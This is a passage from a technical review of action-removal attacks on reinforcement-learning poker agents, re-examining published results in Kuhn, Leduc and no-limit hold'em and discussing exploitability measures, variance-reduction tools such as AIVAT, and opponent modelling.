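NFSP's 0.505 probably has another cause. An NFSP opponent plays its average strategy in about nine hands out of ten, and that average still includes everything it did before the removal. Suppose the average strategy starts at equilibrium and the opponent records only bets from then on. New play makes up about 31% of the record, averaged over the next 10,000 hands, which gives an expected loss of

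2/9 + 0.31 × 7/9 ≈ 0.46

In the remaining tenth of hands, the opponent plays its current best response and wins about 0.93. Together these come to 0.51. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the calculation assumes a perfect starting strategy and instant learning afterwards. Still, the calculation shows how averaging can make an opponent slow to exploit a sudden change in the game.

Kujur also trained agents with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a population of past strategies and trains against a mixture of them. The victim averaged −0.418 with a population of five. Its published results worsened as the population grew, from −0.275 with three strategies to −0.598 with fifteen, although Kujur writes that larger populations improve them. The victim still had no choices, so a larger population can only have helped the opponent find better bets.

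### Is NFSP more robust, or was its opponent weaker?

In the main study's Kuhn experiment, NFSP's opponent was weak before the attack started. The victim averaged +0.12 chips per hand in a seat where it could average at most −0.056 against a perfect opponent. If the five seeds are representative, the opponent in the second seat therefore did at least 0.18 chips per hand worse than a perfect player would have.

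The loss under the mask points the same way. Consider an opponent that goes on playing the ordinary Kuhn equilibrium and never reacts to the published mask. The victim's results, added over the two possible opposing cards, are:

- −3 with the Jack, which it must check and then call
- −1 with the Queen, which it must bet
- +4/3 with the King, which it must check and then fold to a bet

The average over the six deals is −4/9, or about −0.44. The NFSP victim averaged −0.45, as if its opponent had hardly adapted. This is only suggestive, because the mask the adversary learned against NFSP may have differed from the published one.

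Kujur also applied a mask learned against Q-learning to NFSP agents, whose winnings fell by 0.49. Most full-budget Kuhn masks leave the victim few or no decisions. If this one did too, the victim had little chance to defend itself, and the smaller loss was again probably due to the opponent.

The Leduc comparison has a further problem. The combination of tabular Q-learning and a learned mask that sees the victim's private card appears in five of the main study's tables, with different results:

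| Experiment | Victim's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Comparison of private and public information | −2.30 ± 0.39 |
| Comparison with a random mask of equal size | −2.32 ± 0.36 |
| Test of defences | −2.45 ± 0.60 |
| Mask timing | −2.65 ± 0.30 |
| Comparison of algorithms | −3.50 |

The figure of −3.50 has no interval of its own and lies outside the intervals of the other four. If those four are more typical, their average implies a drop of about 2.5 chips per hand for Q-learning. NFSP's drop of 1.57 would then be nearly two-thirds as large, though repeating the NFSP experiment might change that figure too. These experiments may have used different numbers of training hands or adversary updates, which would be enough to change the mask.

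In Leduc-5, neural NFSP again lost less than DQN, which averaged −2.74. The averaging that NFSP adds to DQN could again have slowed the opponent.

Sharing a learner makes no difference for tables. The Kuhn victim averaged −0.948 ± 0.07 both with one shared Q-table and with two separate ones. Sharing does matter for neural networks, because experience in one seat changes estimates for the other. With separate DQN networks in Leduc, the victim averaged −1.53 ± 0.48, against −2.57 ± 0.47 in the main DQN experiment. Kujur presents the separate-network result as evidence that the attack does not depend on sharing, and the victim did still lose heavily. But the loss was about 40% smaller, perhaps because an opponent with its own network learns from fewer hands.

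A fair comparison of the victims would use the same mask and the same opponent for all of them. The fairest opponent would be an exact best response in the masked game, which is easy to compute in Kuhn and Leduc. Without that comparison, the results support the claim that removing actions can hurt a victim trained by any of these algorithms, but they don't show which algorithm is hurt most.

### Mask timing and an opponent that keeps learning

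In Leduc, most of the damage came after the players began learning under the mask. Kujur compared four ways of training and testing the Q-learning victim:

| Training and testing | Victim's average winnings |
|---|---|
| No mask | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Mask only at evaluation | −0.58 ± 0.18 |
| Continued training under the mask | −2.65 ± 0.30 |
| Training from scratch under the final mask | −2.71 ± 0.26 |

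The evaluation-only result, a drop of 0.63, measures the immediate harm. The victim lost some good actions, but neither player had learned anything about the mask, so the opponent had not learned to exploit their absence. With continued training, the drop reached 2.70, more than four times as large.

Kujur describes the larger loss as a long-run failure to adapt. It probably owes more to the opponent, which was learning at the same time and had far more to gain. The victim's own learning should have helped it choose among the actions that remained. The same pattern appears in Kuhn poker under the published mask, where the victim gets −0.44 against an unchanged equilibrium opponent and −7/6 against a best response. The victim has no choices in either case, so neither result reflects a mistake on its part.

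In Leduc, a victim trained from scratch without ever playing the full game did no better than one that had played it, so behaviour left over from normal play was not the main problem.

Kujur directly tested the opponent's role in Kuhn poker. In one condition both players kept learning, and in the other the opponent was a frozen copy from before the attack. The victim averaged −0.975 ± 0.09 against the learning opponent and −0.841 ± 0.36 against the frozen one. Kujur reads this as evidence that self-play amplifies the attack, but the second interval is wide enough to contain the first.

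The frozen opponent also complicates this comparison. Against a second player who sticks to the equilibrium, no Kuhn mask can push the victim below −4/9, so the average of −0.841 suggests that the frozen opponents were not playing the equilibrium. A frozen Q-learning agent nearly always takes the same action with a given card, and the adversary can tailor its mask to those actions. The actions differ between seeds, which could explain the wide interval.

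The companion study's results are clearer because it removes the same actions from the victim in every condition. When the victim could not bet or call, it lost about four times as much to a learning opponent as to a fixed equilibrium opponent. It lost only 0.141 when both players stopped learning at the moment of removal. By the formula for the opponent's bets, an equilibrium player would have won more than that, so the frozen Q-learning opponents must have been bluffing too rarely.

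Kujur concludes from this that mutual adaptation, rather than the missing actions, drives the collapse. The split suggests instead that the removal sets the value of the game at −1 before anyone adapts, and that the opponent's learning determines how much of that loss the victim suffers. A victim facing a weak or frozen opponent is just as vulnerable, but its winnings don't yet reflect this.

Kujur reports that the collapse in Kuhn takes four hands on average, but full exploitation should take more than a hundred. An opponent that normally checks the Queen would try betting it at random only about once in forty hands, and would usually need several wins before preferring the bet. The figure of four probably marks the first clear sign of losses. The longer delay hardly affects an average over 10,000 hands.

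### Moving a mask to another victim

An adversary doesn't need access to the agent it attacks. Kujur trained a mask in Kuhn poker against one Q-learning agent and applied it unchanged to new agents, each of which had 10,000 hands of normal training followed by 10,000 under the mask. The new agents averaged −1.032 ± 0.009. When the adversary learned a new mask for each agent, the average was −0.872 ± 0.134, so the transferred mask did slightly more harm than the custom ones.

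The mask targets the rules and the cards, which are the same for every victim. If it leaves the new victim no choices, that victim's strategy doesn't matter and only the opponent has anything to learn. The transferred result is very close to the −1.04 expected under the published mask. A custom mask requires training the adversary again, which sometimes goes badly. The much wider interval for custom masks fits this explanation.

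A transferred mask also stays fixed from the first hand, so the opponent has all 10,000 hands to exploit it, whereas a custom mask keeps changing while the adversary learns. The experiment therefore shows that a finished mask can be reused, at least in a game as small as Kuhn. It is weaker evidence that transferred masks are better than custom ones, because the opponent had different amounts of practice in the two conditions.

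### What "no recovery" can mean

Kujur reports that victims do not recover even with much longer training under the mask. This is true almost by definition in Kuhn with a full-budget mask, because a player with one legal action at every decision has nothing to learn and more training can only help its opponent.

The Leduc masks usually leave the victim some choices, so it could in principle improve. The main evidence on whether it does comes from NFSP in Leduc-5, where Kujur continued training the victim for another 15,000 hands under the fixed mask after the adversary had finished learning. The victim's average moved between −1.2 and −2.1 with no upward trend.

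This could mean that the victim was already close to the best result the masked game allows and had little to recover, or that it was playing badly and 15,000 hands were too few for it to improve. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Reddi and colleagues did not reach an equilibrium with NFSP in ordinary Leduc, a smaller game with no mask, even after 10 million samples.

The other learning curves end well above the reported averages. Kujur describes three single-seed runs to show that the reported losses are final values. In Leduc, however, the Q-learning victim ends at −0.40 and the NFSP victim at −0.51, while their averages in the comparison of algorithms are −3.50 and −1.58. In Kuhn, the Q-learning victim hovers between −0.2 and −0.4 instead of reaching −0.98. This may be because the curves include hands played while the adversary was still trying out different deletions,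 whereas the main results use its finished mask. Whatever the reason, the curves cannot confirm that training settles at the reported averages.

A calculation could show why the victim loses under the mask in ordinary Leduc. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which the companion study already uses to solve the unmasked game, can also solve the masked one. The solution would give the most that any victim could guarantee under the mask. An exact best response to the trained victim in the same masked game would show how much that victim guarantees. If the two figures were close, the mask itself would account for the loss, whereas a large gap would mean that the victim had failed to learn.

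The companion study found a full recovery when the actions came back. In Kuhn poker, Kujur removed all bets and calls after 10,000 hands and restored them after 15,000. The Q-learning victim averaged −0.035 before the removal, −0.927 during it and −0.025 afterwards. It had kept its old value estimates for betting and calling, because a table entry changes only when the agent takes that action. A neural network shares its weights between actions, so training under a mask could overwrite what it had learned about the missing ones. Kujur mentions this risk for deeper networks, but the recovery experiment used only a table.

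## Whether larger games are more vulnerable

Leduc-N keeps the rules of Leduc poker but uses N card ranks, with two cards of each rank. Kujur reports that a learned mask did 2.2 times as much damage as a random mask in ordinary Leduc and 4.8 times as much in Leduc-20. This suggests that adversaries choose their targets better in larger games. "More vulnerable" could also mean that the victim loses more chips per hand, or that a legal opponent can win more from the agent, and the answer differs for each meaning.

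### The learned mask's advantage over a random one

Kujur trained DQN agents in four sizes of Leduc, with five seeds each, against a neural network adversary. The table gives the victim's average winnings in chips per hand and two versions of the ratio.

| Game | Victim's information sets | No mask | Random mask | Learned mask | Published ratio | Ratio of added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
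| Leduc | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 ± 0.47 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Leduc-5 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 ± 0.23 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Leduc-10 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 ± 0.23 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Leduc-20 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 ± 0.15 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The published ratio divides the victim's average loss under the learned mask by its average loss under the random mask. Both losses include chips that the victim would have lost without a mask, so the last column subtracts those first. In Leduc-20, for example, the learned mask added 2.91 chips to the loss and the random mask added 0.54, a ratio of 5.4. Calculated this way, the ratio jumps between Leduc and Leduc-5 and then stays roughly level.

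Kujur also fitted a line to the ratio against the logarithm of the number of information sets, and reports a slope of 1.56 and a correlation of 0.79. The ratios in the last column give the same values. The published ratios would give 1.24 and 0.87, so the regression and the headline result appear to use different definitions of the ratio.

The correlation of 0.79 comes from only four points. With that few, if the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so one at least as far from zero as 0.79 would occur 21% of the time. The upward slope also depends entirely on ordinary Leduc, without which the slope is about −0.3. Kujur describes the result as an empirical trend and not a scaling law, but one jump followed by three similar values is weak evidence even for a trend.

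The regression also uses the published count of about 50 information sets for ordinary Leduc, instead of 144. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives 288 for the two players together, which agrees with 144 each. Counted the same way, each player in Leduc-N has 3N information sets in the first round and 15N² in the second, for a total of 390, 1,530 and 6,060 in the three larger games. The published counts for those games are slightly lower, possibly because the agents never reached some situations. With 144 in the regression, the correlation falls to 0.67, and chance alone would produce one that strong about a third of the time.

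### Why the ratio jumps

The learned mask did only slightly more damage in Leduc-5 than in Leduc, 2.59 chips against 2.47. The random mask's damage fell by more than half, from 1.07 chips in Leduc to 0.45 in Leduc-5. The gap between the two therefore widened mostly because random masks became less harmful.

One possible but untested reason is that the effect of a random mask varies less when there are more cards. With three ranks, a mask may happen to stop the victim from folding two of its three possible cards before the public card is dealt, and the opponent can learn to bet more often. With twenty ranks, the share of cards the victim can't fold is likely to be closer to the average, which leaves the opponent less of a pattern to exploit.

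Random masks did less harm than learned ones in ordinary Leduc even when they deleted as much, so smaller deletions do not explain the difference in that game. In Kujur's experiment with tabular Q-learning, the learned masks covered 64.8 information sets on average, and each random mask covered the same number. The victim averaged −2.32 ± 0.36 under the learned masks and −1.03 ± 0.24 under the random ones. In a separate diagnostic, the random mask affected 76% of the victim's decisions and the learned mask 66%, so the learned mask's advantage did not come from interfering more often.

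These controls are good evidence that the choice of targets matters in Leduc. The larger games, where the ratio is more than twice as high, have no equivalent control.

The ratio also varies with things other than size. In Leduc-5, it was 5.8 for DQN but only 2.3 for neural NFSP. Kujur also tested two games without cards. The ratio was 1.9 in a chase on a 5 × 5 grid, where the victim could be in 149 states, and about 1.4 in a resource-collection game on a 4 × 4 grid, with 18,604 states. The resource game has more than three times as many states as Leduc-20, yet its ratio is the lowest of all. Kujur suggests that many of its states are about equally valuable, so an adversary gains little by choosing among them. This is plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to how much a learned mask gains from choosing its targets.

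### Whether the victim loses more chips

Losses to the learned mask rose 18%, from 2.47 chips per hand in Leduc to 2.91 in Leduc-20, which has 38 times as many information sets if Leduc has 144. The interval for ordinary Leduc is wide enough that there may be no real increase.

Adding ranks to the deck does not change the size of the bets, so under the stated rules the most a player can lose in one hand should stay at 13 chips. Kujur instead lists maximums of 13 chips in Leduc, 17 in Leduc-5, 21 in Leduc-10 and 41 in Leduc-20. As a share of these maximums, the damage falls from 19% to 15%, 14% and 7%, which would make larger games less vulnerable. If the maximum is 13 in every game, the shares would be 19%, 20%, 23% and 22%.

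A simple mask shows how little the number of ranks has to matter. It makes the same deletions whatever cards the victim holds:

1. In the first round, delete the check, so the victim has to bet. If the opponent raises, delete the fold, so the victim has to call. Each player now has five chips in the pot.
2. In the second round, delete the check again, so the victim has to bet four more chips. If the opponent raises, delete the call, so the victim has to fold.

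An opponent who always raises wins nine chips from every hand in both Leduc and Leduc-20. A mask that used the victim's cards could take slightly more. For example, when a victim in ordinary Leduc holds a Jack and the public card is a Queen, forcing a final call costs the victim 9.75 chips on average instead of nine. The maximum a mask can take is therefore between 9 and 13 chips per hand at every size. The learned masks took about a third of the lower figure.

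A milder mask makes the victim bet and call throughout. Against a best response, the victim then loses 2.37 chips per hand in Leduc, 2.33 in Leduc-5, 2.61 in Leduc-10 and 2.70 in Leduc-20. The measured losses are somewhat higher but follow a similar pattern. The adversary's network had only 20 to 25 updates, which seems too few to learn a separate choice for each of thousands of information sets but might be enough to learn a rough rule like this one. Counting which actions the networks deleted would show whether they learned it.

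### Less training in the larger games

These experiments differed in training length and network size as well as game size. The Leduc agents played 20,000 hands before the attack and 10,000 during it, while the Leduc-20 agents played 30,000 and 12,500. That is about 208 hands per information set in Leduc but fewer than eight in Leduc-20. The victim and the adversary also had larger networks in Leduc-10 and Leduc-20 than in Leduc.

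Eight hands per information set is very little to learn from, but it limits a neural network less than it would limit a table, because the network can apply what it learns with one card to similar cards.

Too little training could bias the results in either direction. A poorly trained victim loses more because it makes worse use of its remaining actions, but a poorly trained opponent misses chances to exploit the mask. Because the agents differ in quality between games, the experiment does not isolate the effect of game size.

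Calculating the exact value of each masked game would separate the two. This is feasible because all four games are far smaller than the ones in which Rudolph and colleagues computed best responses. Until someone does that, the Leduc results show only that DQN victims remain badly exposed to action removal as the deck grows, not that their exposure increases.

### Local best response in full-size poker

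Opponents of full-size poker agents may be able to find weaknesses that training missed, using only legal moves. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each have two private cards, up to five public cards appear over four betting rounds, and a player may bet any number of their remaining chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called *local best response* (LBR). It is a program that plays ordinary hands against the agent but can look up the agent's action probabilities for any hand it might hold. At each decision it works as follows:

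1. It keeps a *range*, which is a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards the agent could have. At the start of a hand, all pairs that don't conflict with LBR's own cards are equally likely.
2. After each action by the agent, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the agent's probability of taking that action with it. It then rescales the results to add up to one.
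3. It calculates its chance of winning against this range if nobody bets again, and from that the expected profit of calling.
4. For each bet size it considers, it calculates how often the agent would fold, and its chance of winning against the hands that would not fold.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected profit, or folds if every alternative would lose money.

The expected profit of a bet is

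*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + bet) − (1 − *w*) × (call + bet)]

where *f* is the probability that the agent folds, *w* is LBR's chance of winning if the agent does not fold, and "call" is the amount LBR must first put in to match an earlier bet.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and LBR has a weak hand that would win 30% of the time. Checking is worth 3 chips. If LBR bets 10, the agent would fold 70% of its range, and LBR would win only 10% of the time against the rest. The bet is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 4.9 chips, so LBR bluffs.

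LBR's winnings, like those of a trained exploiter, are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The bound can be loose because LBR looks only one action ahead and assumes that all betting then stops. Lisý and Bowling show this with a player who always calls. The best response is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything with the better hands, which wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR bets everything as soon as it is a slight favourite and wins only 34. When they made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

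### What strong programs lost

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. All four were built with counterfactual regret minimisation on a simplified version of hold'em that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. A fifth program kept every hand separate but could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything.

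The table shows how much LBR won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The 95% intervals range from ±37 to ±152. In the bottom two rows, LBR only checked or called until the last two betting rounds.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program with separate hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or everything | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
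| 56 bet sizes | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the average of the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large. Each competition program lost more than four times that amount in its worst test. This weakness had not shown in matches, where fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs of 2016. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to LBR than Act1 did.

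The comparison with folding understates how much these programs had learned. LBR won 80.7 big blinds per hand from a player who chose legal actions at random, about twenty times what it won from Slumbot.

An agent can be hard to exploit even in a large game. Limit hold'em, in which the bets have fixed sizes, has about 10^14 decision points. A program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015, using more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage. Solving no-limit hold'em the same way would take an impractical amount of computation, so designers simplify the game, and the simplifications create weaknesses.

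### Bet sizes the agent never trained on

One such weakness appears when an opponent bets an amount that the simplified game left out, because the program has to treat it as one of the bet sizes that game includes. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the opponent bets 20, but the program rounds this down to a bet of 10. Calling a bet of 10 is profitable with any hand that wins more than a third of the time, but calling the real bet requires winning more than 40% of the time. With a hand that wins 35% of the time, the program calls and loses 2.5 chips on average. It also plays the rest of the hand as if the pot held 30 chips instead of 50.

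Against the program with separate hands, a true best response limited to the program's four actions wins just 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the program is close to an equilibrium of its simplified game. But local best response (LBR) won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes, from a twentieth of the pot to all-in. With only five sizes, it won 1,849. LBR still won 1,981 ± 224 when the program chose at random between the two nearest bets it knew, instead of always rounding to the same one.

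Unfamiliar bet sizes mattered much less for the two Hyperborean programs. LBR won 4,743 and 4,789 from them using only bet sizes they had trained on. Letting it use other sizes raised the first figure to 5,062 and did not raise the second. Most of the programs' losses came from treating different hands as identical.

DeepStack, which beat professional players at no-limit hold'em in 2016, avoids rounding the opponent's bet by calculating a new strategy from the actual size of the pot each time it acts. Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that LBR lost between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind per hand to DeepStack in four tests, one of which included the 56 bet sizes on the turn, the third round of betting. DeepStack plays the same game as the competition programs, so their heavy losses probably came more from how they simplified the game than from its size.

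Even so, LBR's loss to DeepStack doesn't prove that DeepStack has no weaknesses, because LBR also lost 536 to the program with separate hands in a test that a true best response would have won by 90.

### Hold'em agents trained with PPO

*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies local best response (LBR) to an agent that learned no-limit hold'em through self-play with a modified form of PPO. Training limited the effect of unusually large updates and matched the agent against its current self and the best of its earlier versions. The agent beat Slumbot by 111 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 100,000 hands. LBR lost to it by about 336 thousandths per hand over 40,000 hands.

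Li and colleagues take this as a sign of low exploitability, while acknowledging that it doesn't show the agent is flawless. The result is encouraging compared with what LBR won from Slumbot, but a lower bound below zero doesn't show how much a better exploiter would win. Beating Slumbot is weak evidence too, because a program that Li and colleagues built from hand-written rules also beat it, by 57, and they describe such programs as easy to exploit.

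OpenHoldem also proposes a stronger test, in which a DQN or similar learner trains against a frozen copy of the agent, but gives no results from it. Such a learner could plan several bets ahead, which LBR can't do. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players make rising claims about hidden digits. DQN exploiters won less from later versions of the self-play agent, but still won about 0.25 units per round. That figure is only a lower bound on what an exploiter could win, and it comes from a different game.

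The main hold'em results for newer learning agents still come from matches. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained an agent that plays about as well as the latest version of Slumbot. Its network produces several bell curves over possible bet sizes and a probability of using each curve, instead of choosing from a short list of bets. As a result, the agent encounters many more bet sizes during training and never has to round an opponent's bet to a familiar size.

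This could remove much of the weakness LBR found in the program with four actions. However, in self-play the agent practises mainly against the sizes it bets most often itself. An exploiter could look for sizes the agent seldom uses, and a draw with Slumbot doesn't show how well the agent would respond to them.

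## What hidden cards make harder for a defender

A defender who suspects a weakness in a chess program can search for the move that loses. Schmid notes that when both players see everything, some optimal strategy never randomises. The defender can therefore judge each move on its own. Hidden cards often force a good player to randomise, so the defender may not be able to tell from a single move whether the player has a weakness.

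### Frequencies instead of moves

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium at *a* = 0, except that it calls a bet with a Queen half the time instead of a third of the time. An opponent who stops bluffing wins an extra 1/36 of a chip per hand on average. An observer can't identify the mistake from a single call or fold, because a perfect player would also sometimes call and sometimes fold with a Queen. Even if the observer can see the player's cards, it takes about 30 of these decisions, or about 140 hands, before the difference between a half and a third exceeds the usual 95% margin of error.

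Even then, the calling rate may not be a mistake, because it is correct at *a* = 1/6, where the first player also bets one Jack in six and half of its Kings. The designer can read the agent's probabilities directly, without sampling, but still has to know which combinations of frequencies are correct.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* tested how quickly a program can find such weaknesses from play. Its twelve "diffuse" Leduc opponents make no single obvious blunder but differ slightly from an equilibrium player at every decision. A best response wins 0.20 to 1.84 chips a hand from them. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% required roughly 1,000 observations, but 800 hands supplied only tens of observations for each type of situation.

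An ordinary significance test would need about 24 observations to detect the same shift. The program needs more because it monitors thirty frequencies at once, tests them repeatedly, and ignores small departures from equilibrium. These precautions prevent false alarms but make it slow. It found enough evidence to act against one of the twelve opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000.

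### Repairing one hand changes another

At *a* = 1/3, the first player in Kuhn poker opens by betting every King and one Jack in three. If an agent bets every Jack as well, the opponent's best response is to call with every Queen, and the agent loses two chips each time it holds the Jack. A designer who looks at the results card by card might stop the agent from betting the Jack at all.

The table shows the agent's average results against a best response. In every row, the agent plays the King and the Queen as in the *a* = 1/3 equilibrium. The middle row shows the full equilibrium strategy.

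| Jacks the agent bets | Opponent's Queen facing a bet | Result with Jack | Result with King | Result per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | always calls | −2 | +1.50 | −0.278 |
| One in three | calls one time in three | −1 | +1.17 | −0.056 |
| None | always folds | −1 | +1.00 | −0.111 |

The repair cuts the agent's average loss with the Jack to one chip. But the agent still loses twice as much per hand as a perfect player, because the opponent no longer calls when the agent bets with the King. The Jack's results don't show this problem, since the average loss with the Jack is the same in the last two rows.

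The right rate for bluffing with the Jack depends on how often the agent bets the King, so an adversary that stops the agent from opening with a bet when it holds the King also makes the Jack's bluff a mistake. If the agent still bets the Jack one time in three, all its opening bets are bluffs, and the opponent can safely call with the Queen.

The agent can recover completely by switching to the equilibrium at *a* = 0, but it has to change its play with the two cards the adversary left alone. Against a best response, it loses 2/9 of a chip per hand if it changes neither, 1/9 if it only stops bluffing with the Jack, and 1/6 if it only reduces its calls with the Queen from two-thirds to one-third. It has to make both changes to bring the loss back to 1/18.

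The deletion here affects hands that can't follow from the masked one, because the agent holds a different card in them. A defender who repairs only the masked information set and those after it would miss both changes.

### How long luck can hide a loss

A defender who watches only the agent's winnings has to separate an attack from bad cards. The number of hands at which a loss reaches the 95% margin of error is roughly

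*n* = (1.96 × standard deviation / loss)²

Here the loss is the drop in average winnings per hand, and the standard deviation measures how much winnings vary from hand to hand. In Kuhn poker, the standard deviation at equilibrium is between about 1.2 and 1.35 chips, depending on *a*. If it is 1.3 chips, a loss of 0.2 chips per hand takes about 160 hands to detect.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured standard deviations of about 3.5 chips in Leduc and 13 big blinds in no-limit hold'em. The formula then gives the following:

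| Game | Loss per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, full-budget mask | 1 chip | 7 |
| Kuhn, never bluffing with the Jack | 0.056 chips | 2,100 |
| Leduc, mask applied only at evaluation | 0.63 chips | 120 |
| Leduc, no bets or raises | 0.165 chips | 1,700 |
| No-limit hold'em | 0.05 big blinds | 260,000 |

These figures are optimistic because, with exactly *n* hands, the measured loss exceeds the margin only about half the time. Detecting the loss 80% of the time takes twice as many hands. An attack can also raise the standard deviation by making the pots larger. In Leduc, the standard deviation rose to 5.8 chips when an equilibrium player faced an opponent that called or raised at random.

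In a hold'em match against four professional players, the program Claudico lost more than nine big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, which took seven days to play. Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. For a loss of that size, 0.09 big blinds per hand, the formula also gives about 80,000 hands.

Luck can hide an action-removal attack only if nobody checks the agent's list of actions. The legal actions depend on the rules and the betting, which are both public, so a program could compare the list with the rules and detect a missing call the first time it happened. This check would not help against an opponent who plays legally and exploits an action that the agent takes too often or too rarely.

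### Correcting for luck

Evaluators need fewer hands if they remove some of the luck from each result. One simple method is duplicate poker, which Li and colleagues include in their evaluation rules. Two programs play a set of hands, then swap seats and replay the same cards, so neither gets better cards overall.

Another method adjusts each result for the value of the cards. In Kuhn poker at *a* = 0, the first player wins an average of 7/6 chips with the King, which is 11/9 above its overall average of −1/18. The evaluator subtracts 11/9 from every result with the King, so a one-chip win counts as −2/9. With the Jack, the evaluator adds 17/18, so the usual one-chip loss counts as −1/18, the same as the overall average. The adjustments average to zero over the three cards, so they don't bias the total.

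AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, extends this idea. It also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, and it averages over the private cards that player could have held. In no-limit hold'em it reduced the standard deviation from 13 to about 4 big blinds. Detecting a loss of 0.05 big blinds then takes about 25,000 hands instead of 260,000.

The AIVAT correction can change the apparent winner. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, compare the raw and corrected results of Pluribus, a program that played six-player hold'em against professionals. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 88). After correction, its estimated result was a win of 48 thousandths per hand (standard error 25).

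Action removal would undermine this correction, because AIVAT needs the probabilities with which the agent really acts. Suppose an agent intends to call with the King 99% of the time, and an adversary deletes the call. The agent folds and loses one chip. An evaluator who doesn't know about the deletion treats the fold as a rare, unlucky choice. The hand was worth 1.97 chips before the fold under the agent's intended strategy, so a simple correction adds 2.97 and records a win of 1.97, which hides the effect of the attack.

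AIVAT averages over several possible cards, so its adjustment would differ, but its formula depends on the same probabilities. An evaluator who suspects interference could correct only for the cards, since a mask doesn't change the deck. Burch and colleagues found that MIVAT, an older method of this kind, reduced the standard deviation in hold'em only from 13 to 10.6 big blinds. That reduces the number of hands needed by about a third, compared with nine-tenths for AIVAT.

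AIVAT's value estimates are another weak point. AIVAT remains unbiased with any estimates chosen in advance, but by tuning them to the Pluribus data after seeing the hands, Kim and Sandholm could "prove" that each of the fourteen players had won, and also that each had lost. An adversary who controlled the estimates could hide a loss in the same way. Kim and Sandholm propose fixing the estimates before the evaluation starts.

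They also propose giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain, which they say reduces the number of hands needed by 43%. That figure compares two versions of their method, one of which had a larger standard error than the raw results. The saving is about 27% compared with the raw results. Their method corrects only for the cards, so it might still suit an evaluator who can't trust the agent's action probabilities.

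### Teaching an adaptive agent a false picture

An agent that adapts to its opponent can win more than an equilibrium player, but an opponent can also mislead it without interfering with the game. This risk is well known in research on opponent modelling. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* refers to 2004 work by McCracken and Bowling that limited how much an agent could lose by relying on a model of its opponent.

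In Kuhn poker, suppose an adaptive agent plays first and starts from the equilibrium at *a* = 0. The opponent stops bluffing with the Jack, which doesn't change its average result as long as the agent keeps calling with a third of its Queens. When the agent notices and starts folding every Queen, its own average result improves from −1/18 to zero. The opponent then bluffs with every Jack, and the agent's average result drops to −1/6.

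The opponent gives up 1/18 of a chip per hand while the agent exploits the false pattern, then gains an extra 1/9 of a chip per hand after the switch. The deception is therefore profitable if the agent takes more than half as many hands to correct its play as it spent exploiting the pattern.

A Q-learning agent with Kujur's settings could wrongly learn to fold the Queen after a single hand. If calling and folding both start with an estimated value of −1, one losing call lowers the estimate for calling to −1.1, and the agent switches to folding. It then calls only when it explores, in 7.5% of these decisions, and half of those calls win once the opponent bluffs every Jack. So the agent needs about 27 of these decisions on average, or roughly eighty hands, to find a winning call.

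Folding slows the correction because it leaves the opponent's card hidden. An agent that folds the Queen never learns whether that bet was a bluff. In Leduc, the program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* must spread its observations over the cards the opponent might have held. In the version of liar's dice it plays, the dice are revealed, so this source of error disappears.

The same paper tested deception with an opponent that played with a strong pattern of mistakes until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Without a limit on how much it could risk, the program lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand in Leduc, and its expected loss on the worst individual hands reached 3.24. The mistakes it had detected were real, so better statistics on past hands would not have prevented the loss.

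This kind of deception doesn't work on an agent that has stopped learning, because nothing the opponent does changes the agent's strategy. But the agent keeps whatever weaknesses it had when training ended.

### What the attacker needs to see

Hidden cards could also make an attack harder if the adversary can't see them either. Kujur tested this in Leduc by comparing an adversary that saw only the betting and the public card with one that also saw the victim's private card.

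| Mask | Victim's average winnings |
|---|---|
| None | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Random | −0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Learned from public information | −1.71 ± 0.58 |
| Learned with sight of the private card | −2.30 ± 0.39 |

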